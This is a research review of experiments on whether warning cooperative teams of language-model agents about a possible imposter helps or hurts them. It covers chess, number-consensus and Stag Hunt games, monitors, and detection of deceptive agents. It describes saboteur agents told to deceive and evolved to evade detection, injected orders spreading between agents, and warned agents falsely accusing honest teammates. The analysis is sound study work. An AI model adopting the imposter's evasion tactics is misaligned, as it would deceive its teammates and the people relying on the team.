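# The benefits and costs of suspicion in cooperative AI teams that may contain an imposter

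## What does it mean to warn a team about an imposter, and how is the effect measured?

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that works through a task on its own, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers now commonly assign several agents to the same job. Each agent runs separately and has its own prompt, the written instructions that set its role and goal. The agents message each other and must eventually reach a single decision, either by voting or by continuing the discussion until they all propose the same thing.

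*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) had four agents play chess as one side. On each turn, every agent grades one candidate move, reads the others' analyses, recommends a move and then votes. The team plays the move with the most votes. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) used a simpler task, in which agents try to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each agent starts with a random number. In every round, it proposes a number with a short public justification, reads the others' proposals and votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds.

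An agent in such a team has little to go on except what its teammates write, and an imposter's arguments take the same form as everyone else's. The obvious precaution is to warn the agents that there may be an imposter among them. However, warned agents may mistake a teammate that is merely wrong for an imposter.

### Imposters, weak members and misled members

An imposter is a team member that secretly works against the team's goal while appearing to cooperate. An honest agent pursues the team's goal, even if it does so badly. Messages don't reveal which aim an agent has. An honest agent that misreads a chessboard can confidently recommend a terrible move, and its teammates can't tell from the recommendation alone whether it is a mistake or sabotage.

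In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) distinguish faulty agents from adversarial ones, but assume that the other agents cannot tell them apart. A faulty agent follows the agreed procedure but produces wrong results, through limited ability or error. An adversarial agent may depart from the procedure in any way.

Outside text can also lead an honest agent astray. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious message disguised as an urgent order. Some agents that accepted the order passed it on to other agents, which passed it on again. Such an agent can do as much damage as an imposter, but it has no secret aim of its own. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a software framework for testing teams of agents, accordingly treats compromised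 agents, instructions planted in files or web pages, and failures with no attacker as separate settings.

Many papers call a hostile member a Byzantine agent. The term comes from distributed computing, the study of how separate machines work together. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors who tell different colleagues different things. The generals represent the parts of a computer system, and the traitors represent broken parts that send conflicting information to the rest. The paper proves that with ordinary unsigned messages, no procedure can guarantee agreement among the loyal generals unless more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal.

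A Byzantine agent is a participant that may behave arbitrarily or maliciously. An imposter is one kind of Byzantine agent. Papers differ in how they use "Byzantine". Lee and colleagues count faulty agents, including weak ones, as both Byzantine and honest. Berdoz and colleagues reserve the word for a saboteur secretly instructed to blend in and prevent agreement, which is an imposter in the sense used here. Their saboteur must send the same message to everyone, so unlike the traitor general, it cannot tell different agents different things.

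### Four cases and two differences

A warning is an instruction telling agents that an imposter may be present, without saying that one is. To measure its effect, a researcher has to compare warned and unwarned teams both with an imposter and without one.

Suppose each team tackles 100 problems, and the average number solved comes out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | No imposter | Imposter present |
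|---|---|---|
| Unwarned team | 80 | 40 |
| Warned team | 72 | 60 |

The cost of suspicion is how much worse the warned team does when no imposter is present: 80 − 72 = 8 problems. The benefit of suspicion is how much better the warned team does when there is one: 60 − 40 = 20 problems. Writing U and W for the scores of the unwarned and warned teams, with a subscript 0 for no imposter and 1 for an imposter:

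cost = U₀ − W₀

benefit = W₁ − U₁

Either figure can be negative, because a warning might make honest teams more careful and improve their work, or it might make a team under attack do even worse. Whether a gain of 20 for teams under attack justifies a loss of 8 for honest teams depends on how often imposters turn up, which is a separate calculation.

The benefit of the warning is 20 problems, the difference between the warned and unwarned teams when both contain an imposter (60 − 40). Comparing the damage the imposter does to each team overstates this benefit. The unwarned team loses 40 problems to the imposter (80 − 40) and the warned team loses only 12 (72 − 60), so the warning seems to have saved 28. The extra 8 are the cost of the warning, because the warned team had already lost those problems to suspicion (80 − 72) and could not lose them to the imposter. Damage avoided, measured this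 way, always equals benefit plus cost, so for a given benefit, a warning scores higher the more it hurts honest teams.

The two teams in each comparison must also face the same conditions apart from the warning. Le Mercier and colleagues had every team play the same 20 chess openings, but their imposter cases match less well. The unwarned team's imposter could start from a candidate move of any quality, while the warned team's imposter always started from a good move and had to argue against it. Le Mercier and colleagues tested early imposters and later ones whose deceptive strategies had evolved to escape detection. In one of these two comparisons, the warned and unwarned teams also faced strategies from different stages of that evolution. These differences make their estimate of the warning's benefit less reliable than their estimate of its cost.

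### Why a defence needs testing when nobody attacks

People who build a defence naturally test it by attacking it. In the invented table, such a test covers only the right-hand column, where the warning raises the score from 40 to 60 and appears to do no harm. It misses the 8 problems lost in the other column, where the team has no imposter.

Peigné and colleagues, whose defences included safety instructions telling the laboratory agents to beware of suspicious messages, note that an evaluation can miss the trade-off if it ignores normal operations. So they ran a second experiment with no attack, in which they gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents still carried out. Hagag and colleagues test this more systematically by pairing every run under attack with an attack-free run on an identical set-up. They define a defence's downside as the drop in the share of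 harmless tasks that the agents complete. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination in its definition of the field.

A defence can cause large losses in performance that a test counting only successful attacks would miss. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) studied agents whose underlying models had been trained to resist malicious instructions. The original models completed between 50.5% and 86.6% of tasks, while the trained models completed between 1.0% and 80.4%. Much of the trouble began at the first step, before the agents had read anything from their tools. The share of valid first actions fell from about 97% to between 23% and 54%. Retraining a model changes it far more than adding a sentence to its prompt, so these figures don't indicate how much a warning would reduce performance.

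### Why a weak honest member belongs in the test

Putting an imposter into a team both adds a liar and removes a useful member, so either change could explain a drop in the team's score.

A fifth case, in which one member is replaced with an agent that is honest but bad at the task, separates the effect of deception from the effect of having an unhelpful member. In the invented example, suppose an unwarned team with a weak honest member solves 70 problems. Then about 10 of the 40 problems lost to the imposter would be lost to any unhelpful member, and the other 30 or so are due to deception. Le Mercier and colleagues ran this case by swapping one agent for a much weaker chess player with no instruction to deceive. The less closely the two bad members match, the less reliable this subtraction is. If the weak agent gives wrong advice less often than the imposter does, part of the apparent effect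 of deception comes from the imposter giving more wrong advice.

The fifth case is also worth running with a warning, because a weak member gives warned agents someone to suspect. Comparing the runs with and without the warning shows whether warned agents treat that member's mistakes as honest errors or as evidence of sabotage.

For some tasks, researchers can also measure how much a team loses to ordinary failure. In the scheduling problems that Hagag and colleagues use, such as fitting patients into hospital departments, a computer can work out the best possible allocation. The gap between that result and what an all-honest team achieves is due entirely to poor coordination, and the team would have lost that much with or without imposters.

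### What to count

The task score is the obvious first measure of a warning's effect. Chess provides an unusually good one because a strong engine can evaluate any position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. But a task score misses harm that doesn't affect the result. A team that spends half its discussion trading accusations still gets full marks if it votes for the right move. Two scores for the same games can also lead to different conclusions. The warned chess teams chose the engine's top-ranked move about as often as the unwarned ones, but finished in worse positions.

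When a group has to converge, one measure is whether it agreed at all. Berdoz and colleagues sort their games into three outcomes. In a valid consensus, all honest agents end on the same number, and that number was some honest agent's starting value. In an invalid consensus, the game stops without meeting that condition. Otherwise time runs out, which computer scientists call a loss of liveness. This measure shows when a team is too wary to finish, a harm that a score can miss. But it doesn't assess the decision itself. In the number game it doesn't matter which number wins, and a team that settled quickly on a bad plan would count as a success. The measure is also no use where the rules force an outcome, as in the chess team's case, where the team always ends up with a move.

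False accusations, in which an agent names an honest teammate as the imposter, are the most direct sign of misplaced suspicion. Researchers can count them in the team's messages because they know who was honest. But the count leaves out suspicions that agents keep to themselves, and an agent may discount a teammate's advice without accusing it. *Trilemma* (2026), an experiment in which agents act for employees and talk to each other over Slack, also captures unspoken doubts. A separate language model reads each agent's whole record, including its reasoning and private notes, and lists every point where the agent comes to believe that another is being untruthful. It also classifies how firmly the agent holds the doubt and how the agent responds. In some runs, an agent doubted a colleague but chose not to probe because of who else was in the channel, a doubt that a count of open accusations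 would have left out.

The judging model can also err. Hagag and colleagues had a person re-grade 100 of their own judge's decisions on a different question, and the person agreed with the judge on 91.

Finally, researchers can measure how much a team reasons. Many current models write out intermediate thoughts before they answer, and researchers can count these in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write and that developers pay for. If a warned team uses more tokens to reach the same decision, its suspicion has cost money even if its score is unchanged. The extra tokens could come from carefully checking a dubious argument or from questioning a teammate's motives at length, and researchers have to read the text to find out which.

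None of these is enough alone, as two results from Hagag and colleagues show. One of their defences was a monitor, a separate model that checks each action before an agent carries it out. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless coding tasks, but the agents tried again and their completion rate did not measurably change. Counting only wrongful blocks would overstate how much the monitor hindered the agents, and counting only completed tasks would miss the time and computation the retries took. Another defence used a second model to summarise everything the agents' tools returned, so that planted instructions would not get through. It lowered the share of coding problems solved by 9.2 percentage points because the summaries lost information.

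### Three prompts that are easy to confuse

A developer's prompt can warn a team that an imposter may exist, leave the subject out, or assure the agents that they are all honest. The team is unwarned in both of the last two cases, but they are different treatments. The cost of suspicion, as defined above, compares the warning with leaving the subject out.

This difference changes how to read one of the main experiments. Berdoz and colleagues say they compare a prompt mentioning that Byzantine agents may exist with one that omits any reference to them. But according to the prompts printed in their appendix, they assured agents in the comparison group that there were "NO Byzantine (malicious) agents" in the network and told them to trust the others. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that an assured team without an imposter solves 84 problems. The gap between assured and warned teams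 is then 12 problems, of which suspicion accounts for 8 and reassurance for 4.

Other wording changes along with the warning. Warned agents play a "Byzantine Consensus Game", and assured agents play a "Cooperative Consensus Game". Warned agents must vote to stop when all the honest agents appear to agree, so they have to guess who is honest, while assured agents only have to see whether everyone agrees. Some of the delay in the warned groups could therefore come from the harder voting rule rather than from distrust. A prompt that kept the same game and voting rule but dropped the sentence about Byzantine agents would separate the two effects.

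## Does suspicion hurt teams when nobody is sabotaging?

With no imposter present, the warned chess teams finished at a median of +46.5 centipawns, compared with +198 for the unwarned teams. A positive score means that the team's position was better than its opponent's. Le Mercier and colleagues tested one model on one game, and they limit their conclusions to chess. In two other experiments, agents cooperated much less under one prompt wording than under another when nobody was sabotaging. But neither experiment compared a warning with no warning, which is the comparison that defines the cost of suspicion. How much they add to the chess result therefore depends on exactly what the prompts told the agents.

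### Agreeing on a number

In the number game of Berdoz and colleagues, a group must settle on one of its members' starting numbers. This takes no skill, because everyone in an honest group could adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round and vote to stop in the second. The only difficulty is getting several agents to converge and to recognise that they have.

Berdoz and colleagues ran 600 games without a saboteur, using groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents and two sizes of Qwen3, an open model. Only 41.6% of the games ended in a valid consensus. The rate was 15.8% with the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and 67.4% with the larger one, Qwen3-14B. It fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

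When its prompt said that Byzantine agents might exist, the larger model reached valid consensus in 59.1% of games. In the comparison condition it did so in 75.4%, and took about half as long to converge. The paper mentions 600 games in total but also 25 per configuration, which would make only 300. The 95% margin of error on the 16-point gap is roughly 10 points either way with 600 games, or 15 with 300.

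Most failures were losses of liveness, meaning that time ran out. Under the voting rule, six agents in a group of eight must vote to stop, so three that keep voting to continue can use up the remaining time even after all eight have settled on the same number. A real team that has to agree before it can act could stall in the same way.

### Warning against reassurance

The comparison prompt assured agents that everyone was honest, so the 16-point gap combines the effects of warning and reassurance. If reassurance did no harm, the loss from suspicion in this game is at most 16 points, and it could be far less.

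The prompts also differed in ways that have little to do with trust. Besides different voting instructions, they had different conditions for losing. In the warned agents' prompt, it counted as a defeat if the game stopped while honest agents still held different numbers. The assured agents' prompt listed only the deadline. So only the warned agents had a stated reason to fear stopping too soon.

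The warned prompt was also inconsistent. One line said that all agents had to propose the same number to win, and another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that took the first line literally and suspected a saboteur might conclude that the group could not win. These differences all give warned agents reasons to hold back from voting to stop, and most failed games failed because they never stopped.

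Berdoz and colleagues also added one to four saboteurs to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the rate of valid consensus, again mostly through timeouts. But all the honest agents in these games had received the warning. Without an unwarned group facing the same saboteurs, the study can't show whether the warning helped them, made things worse or had no effect.

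The saboteurs could also prolong the game without deceiving anyone, because stopping required the votes of two-thirds of the whole group, saboteurs included. In a group of twelve with four saboteurs, that meant all eight honest agents had to vote to stop if the saboteurs always voted to continue. A single hesitant honest agent was then enough to keep the game going.

A follow-up paper, *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), suggests that warned agents can still reach agreement. Fifteen honest agents played a similar game using a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B. Each agent's prompt included a warning that the network might contain Byzantine agents. With no saboteur present, the group agreed in six out of ten games. Anand and Pappas then added a filter that discarded the six lowest and six highest proposals before showing the rest to the agents, and the group agreed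 in all ten games.

The filter left only about three of the fifteen numbers, so the agents had much less to disagree about and did not have to decide whom to believe. Ten games is a small sample, and any common number counted as success, which is easier than reaching the valid consensus of the original game. Since every group received the warning, the experiment can't measure how much the warning itself hurt performance. It does show that a defence against saboteurs can help an honest group, at least when the right answer is whatever most agents already think.

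### A hunt that needs all four players

The other experiment uses a Stag Hunt, a standard game about trust. Hunters can bring down a stag only by working together, but each can catch a hare alone. In the version that El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, gave to language models, four players choose at the same time between stag and hare:

- If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points.
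- If anyone hunts a hare, each hare hunter gets 3 points and each stag hunter gets 0.

Everyone does best if all four hunt the stag, but a player who doubts even one of the others may prefer the certain 3 points. Before choosing, each player broadcasts a single word, which commits it to nothing. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk. El Mir and colleagues ran 20 five-round trials of each condition. The four players were always Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.

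They then limited which words each player could see. In a ring, each player saw only the words of its two neighbours. In a star, the player at the hub saw every word and the other three saw only the hub's. They described these limits in the prompts of some groups but not others. Nobody sabotaged any of these games. The table gives the share of rounds in which all four players hunted the stag.

| Words each player could see | Players told what they could see | Players not told |
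|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70% | 100% |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5% | 100% |
| The hub's only, except for the hub (star) | 0% | 80% |

The players who knew about the limits averaged 2.4 points a round in the ring and 2.3 in the star, less than the 3 they would have earned if they had all hunted hares. The groups missed the reward for trusting each other to hunt the stag, and also fell short of the full reward for cautiously hunting hares, because some players kept trying for the stag while others had given up on it.

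The near-total collapse in the ring came mostly from two of the four models. Llama still hunted the stag 67% of the time and Qwen 59%, but DeepSeek only 8% and Mixtral 7%. Every group contained all four models and needed all four to hunt the stag, so the group success rate could not exceed Mixtral's 7%. A game that needed only three stag hunters would have shown a smaller drop.

Each player's prompt told it only to maximise its own score, so these players were not a team in the sense that the chess players were. None of the prompts mentioned a saboteur. A player that hunts a hare is being careful with its own points and may not suspect anyone of malice. The experiment adds to the number game by showing that agents can stop cooperating without any mention of an imposter, simply because the prompt draws their attention to what they can't see.

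### What the players who were not told believed

The prompts differed in more than whether they told players that information was missing, so this disclosure may not account for all of the harm. El Mir and colleagues roughly conclude that the harm came from knowing about the missing information rather than from lacking it. They suggest that the informed players worried about what the hidden players intended.

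Informed players knew that there were four players, while the other prompts mostly used the phrase "a group of players". The informed players' prompts also included an instruction to consider what unseen players might have said, and the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which by itself encourages doubt. The groups that were not told about the limits saw a filtered history of earlier rounds, so a player might never learn that someone out of sight had hunted a hare.

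These differences mattered. In the row of the table where everyone's words were visible in both groups, one group cooperated in 70% of rounds and the other in 100%. A separate set of games used the standard prompt, which gave the number of players but had no passage about visibility, and all four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds. Most of the 30-point difference may therefore come from mentioning the number of players.

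One way to allow for this is to compare how much each kind of group lost when El Mir and colleagues restricted what it saw. In the ring, informed groups fell from 70% to 5%, a loss of 65 points, while the others lost nothing. In the star, informed groups lost 70 points and the others lost 20. Disclosure still seems to have had a large effect, of around 50 to 65 points. But this comparison can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the suggestive question, because a question about unseen players matters most when some players are unseen.

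The prompt for the players who were not told could also mislead them. According to the appendix, it introduced the words on display as those broadcast by all players, even when some were missing. A player in the ring saw a short list described as complete and had few clues that a fourth player existed, so as far as it could tell, it had heard from everyone. This study therefore has the same weakness as the number game. In both, the comparison group was reassured when it should have been given no reassurance.

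Limited visibility alone doesn't necessarily prevent cooperation in a Stag Hunt. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tested ten copies of a small Qwen model in a version that also required everybody to cooperate. The players exchanged no messages. By default, each saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the previous round, but in some groups players could also see what particular players had done before. The groups settled on the stag at essentially every level of visibility. This fits the idea that the wording, rather than limited visibility, hurt cooperation in the four-player game, although the two studies also used different models and set-ups.

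Other changes of wording can also reduce cooperation. El Mir and colleagues built on a Stag Hunt from *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025). Madmoun and Lahlou also tested a game in which players contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. Their agents first played a series of shorter games that rewarded selfishness, and after each one, another model wrote a strategic lesson for the agents' later prompts. Agents with these lessons earned an average of 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 251.1 for agents that played the same series but received bland advice, such as to consider their options carefully.

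Agents given bland advice almost never mentioned inevitable betrayal in their reasoning. The pessimistic lessons described real selfishness in earlier games, which makes them more like a misleading briefing than a warning about a possible imposter. Even so, agents did worse with these lessons than they would have without them.

The two versions of the same paper give different figures, which is a reason to treat these percentages with caution. The 2025 version reports that one-word messages raised cooperation in the Stag Hunt from 0% to 96.7%, the figure El Mir and colleagues cite as their starting point. The abstract of the published version, Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), gives 48.3%. El Mir and colleagues measured their own baseline, so their comparisons don't depend on the cited figure, but cooperation through cheap talk may be less robust than they assumed.

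Prompt wording that has nothing to do with trust can also affect cooperation. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) told agents which family of models they belonged to, in some cases falsely. In one leadership election, an agent switched its vote to another supposed GPT model, explaining that it did so "as a fellow Gpt agent". If a label can divide a group this way, a drop in cooperation after a warning isn't enough to show that agents believed the warning. Researchers would also need to test an equally long but harmless addition to the prompt.

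### When one player really does defect

El Mir and colleagues also put a real defector into the game by replacing one of the models with a script that always broadcast "stag" and then hunted a hare. The group could no longer succeed without the fourth player, so the remaining question was how quickly the other three would stop trying.

The other players chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round, 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. Some of that decline would have happened anyway, since cooperation also fell from 98% to 85% over five rounds in groups with no defector. With a less predictable defector, which hunted a hare only half the time, cooperation declined more slowly, to 48%.

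The models responded differently to betrayal, which the averages don't show. After the first betrayal, DeepSeek switched permanently to hares in all 19 of its trials, and Mixtral in all 13. Llama did so in only 3 of 13 trials and Qwen in 2 of 15. The models that gave up on the stag earned 2.42 points a round, while those that persisted earned 0.45. In the last round of one game, after four rounds of betrayal, Qwen noted that someone had repeatedly hunted hares, but it hunted the stag again because the players' words sounded so cooperative.

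GPT-4o, which El Mir and colleagues added in later groups, sometimes made the opposite mistake. In the first round of one game, before it had seen anyone defect, GPT-4o chose the hare even though all the players had signalled that they would hunt the stag. It took differences in how they capitalised their words as a possible sign of uncertainty.

El Mir and colleagues describe the two responses as stable types, which fits Mixtral and Qwen well but GPT-4o less well. In four-player groups, GPT-4o switched permanently to the hare in all 27 of its trials, counting those in which it had chosen the hare from the start. In groups of five and six, it did so in only 10 of 27. A model's readiness to distrust others seems to depend partly on the group it is in, so it is risky to use tests of models in one team to predict how a different team containing them will react to a warning.

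One further pair of conditions comes close to measuring both a cost and a benefit. El Mir and colleagues put the defector into a star and told the players about the limits on what they could see. Cooperation among the others fell to 13% when the defector was at the hub and 28% when it was not, compared with 50% when everyone's words were visible. They read this as the star making the attack more damaging. But with a constant defector in the game, cooperating was a waste of effort, and the players in the star actually earned more:

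| Average points per round for the other players | No defector | One defector |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's words visible | 8.0 | 1.5 |
| Star, with players told about the limits | 2.3 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Caution lowered players' scores by 5.7 points a round when nobody was defecting and raised them by around 1 point when somebody was. The rules of the game explain much of this imbalance. With a constant defector, nobody can earn more than 3 points, so caution could have gained at most 1.5. The star also took real information away, and El Mir and colleagues didn't run a star with a defector in which players were unaware that their view was limited. These figures therefore measure the combined effect of having a restricted view and knowing about it, not the effect of a warning. Suspicion has much more room to help in a task where a team can work around a bad member, as the chess teams could by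 outvoting it.

### Would stronger models react the same way?

The Qwen3 models in the number game were small, and most of the Stag Hunt models were old by 2026. Stronger models have far less trouble agreeing. In the coordination tests in *AgentsNet* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.99 and 1.00 out of 1 on reaching consensus, while Llama 4 Scout scored 0.67. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three agents had up to ten rounds of short messages to settle on an answer, and 1,241 of 1,244 groups did so. The low rates of agreement in the number game are clearly not typical of current systems. But neither study compared warned and unwarned groups, so the gap between them could have shrunk as agreement improved, or it could remain.

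The Stag Hunt provides some evidence on newer models. El Mir and colleagues repeated their experiments with two other line-ups, one including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report that their main findings held. Players who were not told about the ring's limits still all cooperated in 96% to 100% of rounds. *Be Careful Who You Trust*, a later study by Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Players were asked to help the group and to consider whether they trusted what others had reported. In honest games, five of the seven models earned the maximum payoff every time.

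So a mild reminder about trust doesn't by itself stop strong models from cooperating. However, these honest games had only two players, and every prompt contained the reminder, so its effect can't be measured. In larger groups, Liu and colleagues secretly reversed some players' choices and invented matching explanations for them. In five-player games where three players had to hunt the stag, four players' choices were reversed, and the original choices would still have succeeded 78% of the time. The models mostly kept cooperating despite a great deal of apparent defection. Mixtral and DeepSeek reacted very differently to a single defector, but the five-player groups could succeed without everyone's help.

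The best evidence that a warning still hurts a capable model's performance remains the chess experiment, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The wording comparisons in the other two studies don't appear to have been repeated on the strongest models of late 2026. Such models may also gain less from a warning, because they are better at noticing a liar without one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent chose between options based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85% accuracy on choosing routes, while Sonnet models fell to 62%.

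Another of Anthropic's tests had no liar. Four agents had to choose between two options when the facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one, and each agent also had information that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Anthropic argues that making agents more sceptical would help them against liars but make them do worse on tasks like this one. An honest agent with the one decisive fact contradicts everyone else, much as a liar would. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, so a better model can avoid the trade-off to some extent, but Anthropic didn't test whether adding a sentence to the prompt could help a weaker model do the same.

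## Why do warned agents turn on honest teammates?

Agents in the chess experiment were warned only that one of them might be an imposter. Yet in teams consisting only of honest copies of the same model, agents flatly accused each other, and one accused itself. Le Mercier and colleagues offer several explanations, supported mainly by excerpts from the games rather than counts of accusations. Studies of language models playing party games such as Werewolf and Among Us, in which they hunt for hidden enemies, provide such counts, but the rules of these games go further than a warning.

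### A possible imposter becomes a certain one

Le Mercier and colleagues compare the warning to Chekhov's gun, the principle that a rifle shown early in a play must eventually go off. Agents seem to assume that the prompt would mention an imposter only if there was one. In the excerpts, the agents state as fact that a teammate is the imposter.

The best numerical evidence comes from games in which agents saw a detector's report that cleared all their teammates. Some agents concluded that they must be the imposter themselves, which follows only if there has to be one. Among the reasoning summaries that discussed the report, agents drew this conclusion in 12.8% when they had been warned and 0.7% when they had not.

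An observer who assumes that a team contains an imposter will be more suspicious of any agent that makes a mistake. Suppose that one in ten teams of four contains an imposter, so each agent starts with a 2.5% chance of being one. If imposters make a certain kind of mistake twice as often as honest agents, that chance should rise to about 5% when an agent makes the mistake. For an observer who is sure that there is an imposter, each agent starts at 25%, and the same mistake raises the chance to 40%.

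Alternatively, the agents may judge the odds correctly but accuse teammates because they think they are expected to. The chess prompts repeated the warning at all three stages of every turn, and a model that tries hard to follow instructions might read this as a request to find an imposter. Researchers could test the two explanations by telling agents the odds, for example that one team in a hundred contains an imposter. This should reduce accusations if the agents had overestimated the danger, but not if they were trying to do what was expected.

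### Mistakes look like lies

Language models often misdescribe a chessboard, and warned agents took such errors for sabotage. In one game without an imposter, three honest agents each accused a different teammate on the same turn. Aria declared Dmitri the imposter for "hallucinating a pawn capture that is physically impossible in this position". Bastien made the same charge against Clara over a square that White's queen was in fact defending.

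Warned agents accuse a weak player more readily because its mistakes can look like deception. In one of the warned games where a much weaker model stood in for one agent, the weaker model honestly misread the board, and its three teammates all called its analysis deceptive. Bastien wrote that "she is clearly the imposter", pointing out that the analysis had put several pieces on the wrong squares.

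This suspicion is partly justified, because imposters have to invent reasons for bad advice, and false claims about the board did expose some of them. It also makes sense to ignore a hopeless analysis, whether or not it comes from an imposter. But honest agents make such errors too, and the chess agents had little way to tell the difference. They could not see earlier turns, so they could not learn that a teammate was usually reliable or that it was always bad at chess.

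Bad luck can look like guilt as well. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly wolves who kill a villager each night, and by day everyone debates and votes on whom to expel. One villager, the Doctor, chooses a player to protect each night. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had language models play 100 games and rate how deceptive each speaker seemed. Suspicion of the Doctor averaged 62.1% after a failed protection and 54.3% after a successful one, even though failure usually means only that the Doctor guessed wrong. Some of the paper's figures conflict, so this result is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. For example, the paper reports an overall accuracy of 52%, but the counts in the same table give 57%.

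### With no obvious culprit, suspicion spreads

Equally good agents all make occasional errors, so any of them can become a suspect, including the agent doing the suspecting. In another warned game without an imposter, Clara reread its own opening analysis and found that it had misjudged what a knight was guarding and had suggested giving up the queen for nothing. It wrote, "Since I generated that absurd reasoning, I must have been the imposter", then added that it might only be malfunctioning.

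An imposter in this experiment received instructions to deceive. Clara had none, so it should have been able to rule itself out as the imposter. It may have failed to do so because each stage of a turn is a separate request to the model. By the second stage, Clara's first analysis was text with a name attached, like any other analysis, and Clara may have judged it as it would a teammate's.

Agents also tend to imagine that others suspect them. In *MafiaScope*, Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev (2026) privately questioned players of Mafia, a game much like Werewolf, after every message, without letting the questions affect the game. In 30 games played by a DeepSeek model, players predicted 1,105 times that a particular opponent suspected them, but that opponent's own answers showed suspicion in only 420 of those cases. Part of the gap arises because milder doubts didn't count as suspicion, and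 the players included real Mafia members with good reason to worry. Still, an agent that wrongly believes it is suspected is likely to use its messages to defend itself.

### Does a visible culprit protect everyone else?

Le Mercier and colleagues describe an effect they call target absorption. They suggest that suspicion does less harm when the agents can all blame the same teammate, because the others can then keep playing the game.

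The scores give this idea little direct support. Warned teams with a weak member finished at a median of +64 centipawns, against +46.5 for warned teams of four equals. The difference is far below the 100 centipawns that Le Mercier and colleagues treat as meaningful, and the teams of equals had the higher average, at +159.2 against +145.2. Having a shared suspect didn't shorten the agents' reasoning either, which took about 240 tokens before each vote in both cases.

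The weak member's effect on each kind of team makes the idea of target absorption seem more plausible. The weak member lowered the unwarned teams' median by 107 centipawns, from +198 to +91, but did not lower the warned teams' median. Target absorption may explain this difference, or warned agents may have ignored the weak member's advice more completely. They may also have been getting so little from their teammates already that losing a good one hardly mattered.

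The games with real imposters don't fit target absorption well either. Imposters that had evolved to escape detection should have made poorer targets than the cruder early ones, yet warned teams finished at +145 against the evolved imposters and only +72 against the early ones. With 20 games per condition, target absorption is no more than a reasonable guess.

### Thinking about trust instead of chess

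Warned agents produced 57% more thinking tokens per turn than unwarned ones. Le Mercier and colleagues argue that the warned agents spent their reasoning on trust instead of the task. The transcripts do show agents arguing over who is honest, but it is less clear that their thinking about chess suffered. They reasoned so much more in total that they could have thought about trust without thinking less about chess. Before the vote, the majority recommended the engine's top move in 68.0% of turns on warned teams and 67.8% on unwarned ones.

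Warned teams abandoned the majority's recommendation at the vote in 5.4% of turns, compared with 2.2% for unwarned teams. Voting raised the unwarned teams' share of top moves to 69.1% but lowered the warned teams' share to 66.9%. Suspicion may therefore do harm by leading teams to abandon good decisions at the last moment, rather than by using up attention. But each of these shifts is only about four turns, so chance could easily account for them.

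### Why the liar is hard to pick out

Warned agents have to judge their teammates while also playing chess. To test whether the judging alone was too hard, Le Mercier and colleagues gave complete discussions to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model the agents run on, and asked it to identify the imposters. It caught 52 of 132, a recall of 0.394. It also accused 22 honest agents, so its precision, the share of its accusations that were correct, was 0.703.

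In most of the misses, the model reasoned that an imposter would push an obviously bad move, so an agent that seemed to argue in good faith for a plausible one had to be honest. But the imposters had been told to avoid the worst move and make a reasonable case for a weak one.

Most of the false accusations fell on agents that had changed their minds. When an agent's recommendation differed from its first analysis, the judge suspected it of steering the team. But the purpose of discussion is to change minds, and in unwarned honest teams it changed the leading choice in 22.9% of turns. Nearly two-thirds of those changes were improvements. Punishing agents for changing their minds discourages the behaviour that makes a team better than a single player.

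Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that the agents' own model can't judge deception, but another of their tests shows that it finds more liars when asked more directly. They gave the same model the four opening analyses and one agent's later message, and asked only about that agent. On a different sample, covering all 240 of their deceptive strategies, the model caught 86.7% of imposters but also flagged 11.1% of honest agents. If such errors are independent, the model would flag at least one member of a team of four honest agents in more than a third of turns.

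### How often agents accuse the innocent

In Among Us, crew members carry out tasks on a spaceship while hidden imposters sabotage them, and players vote to eject suspects. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (Chidichimo, 2026) analysed a set of games between language models with 289 recorded votes against innocent crew members and 719 against imposters. About 29% of these votes were false accusations.

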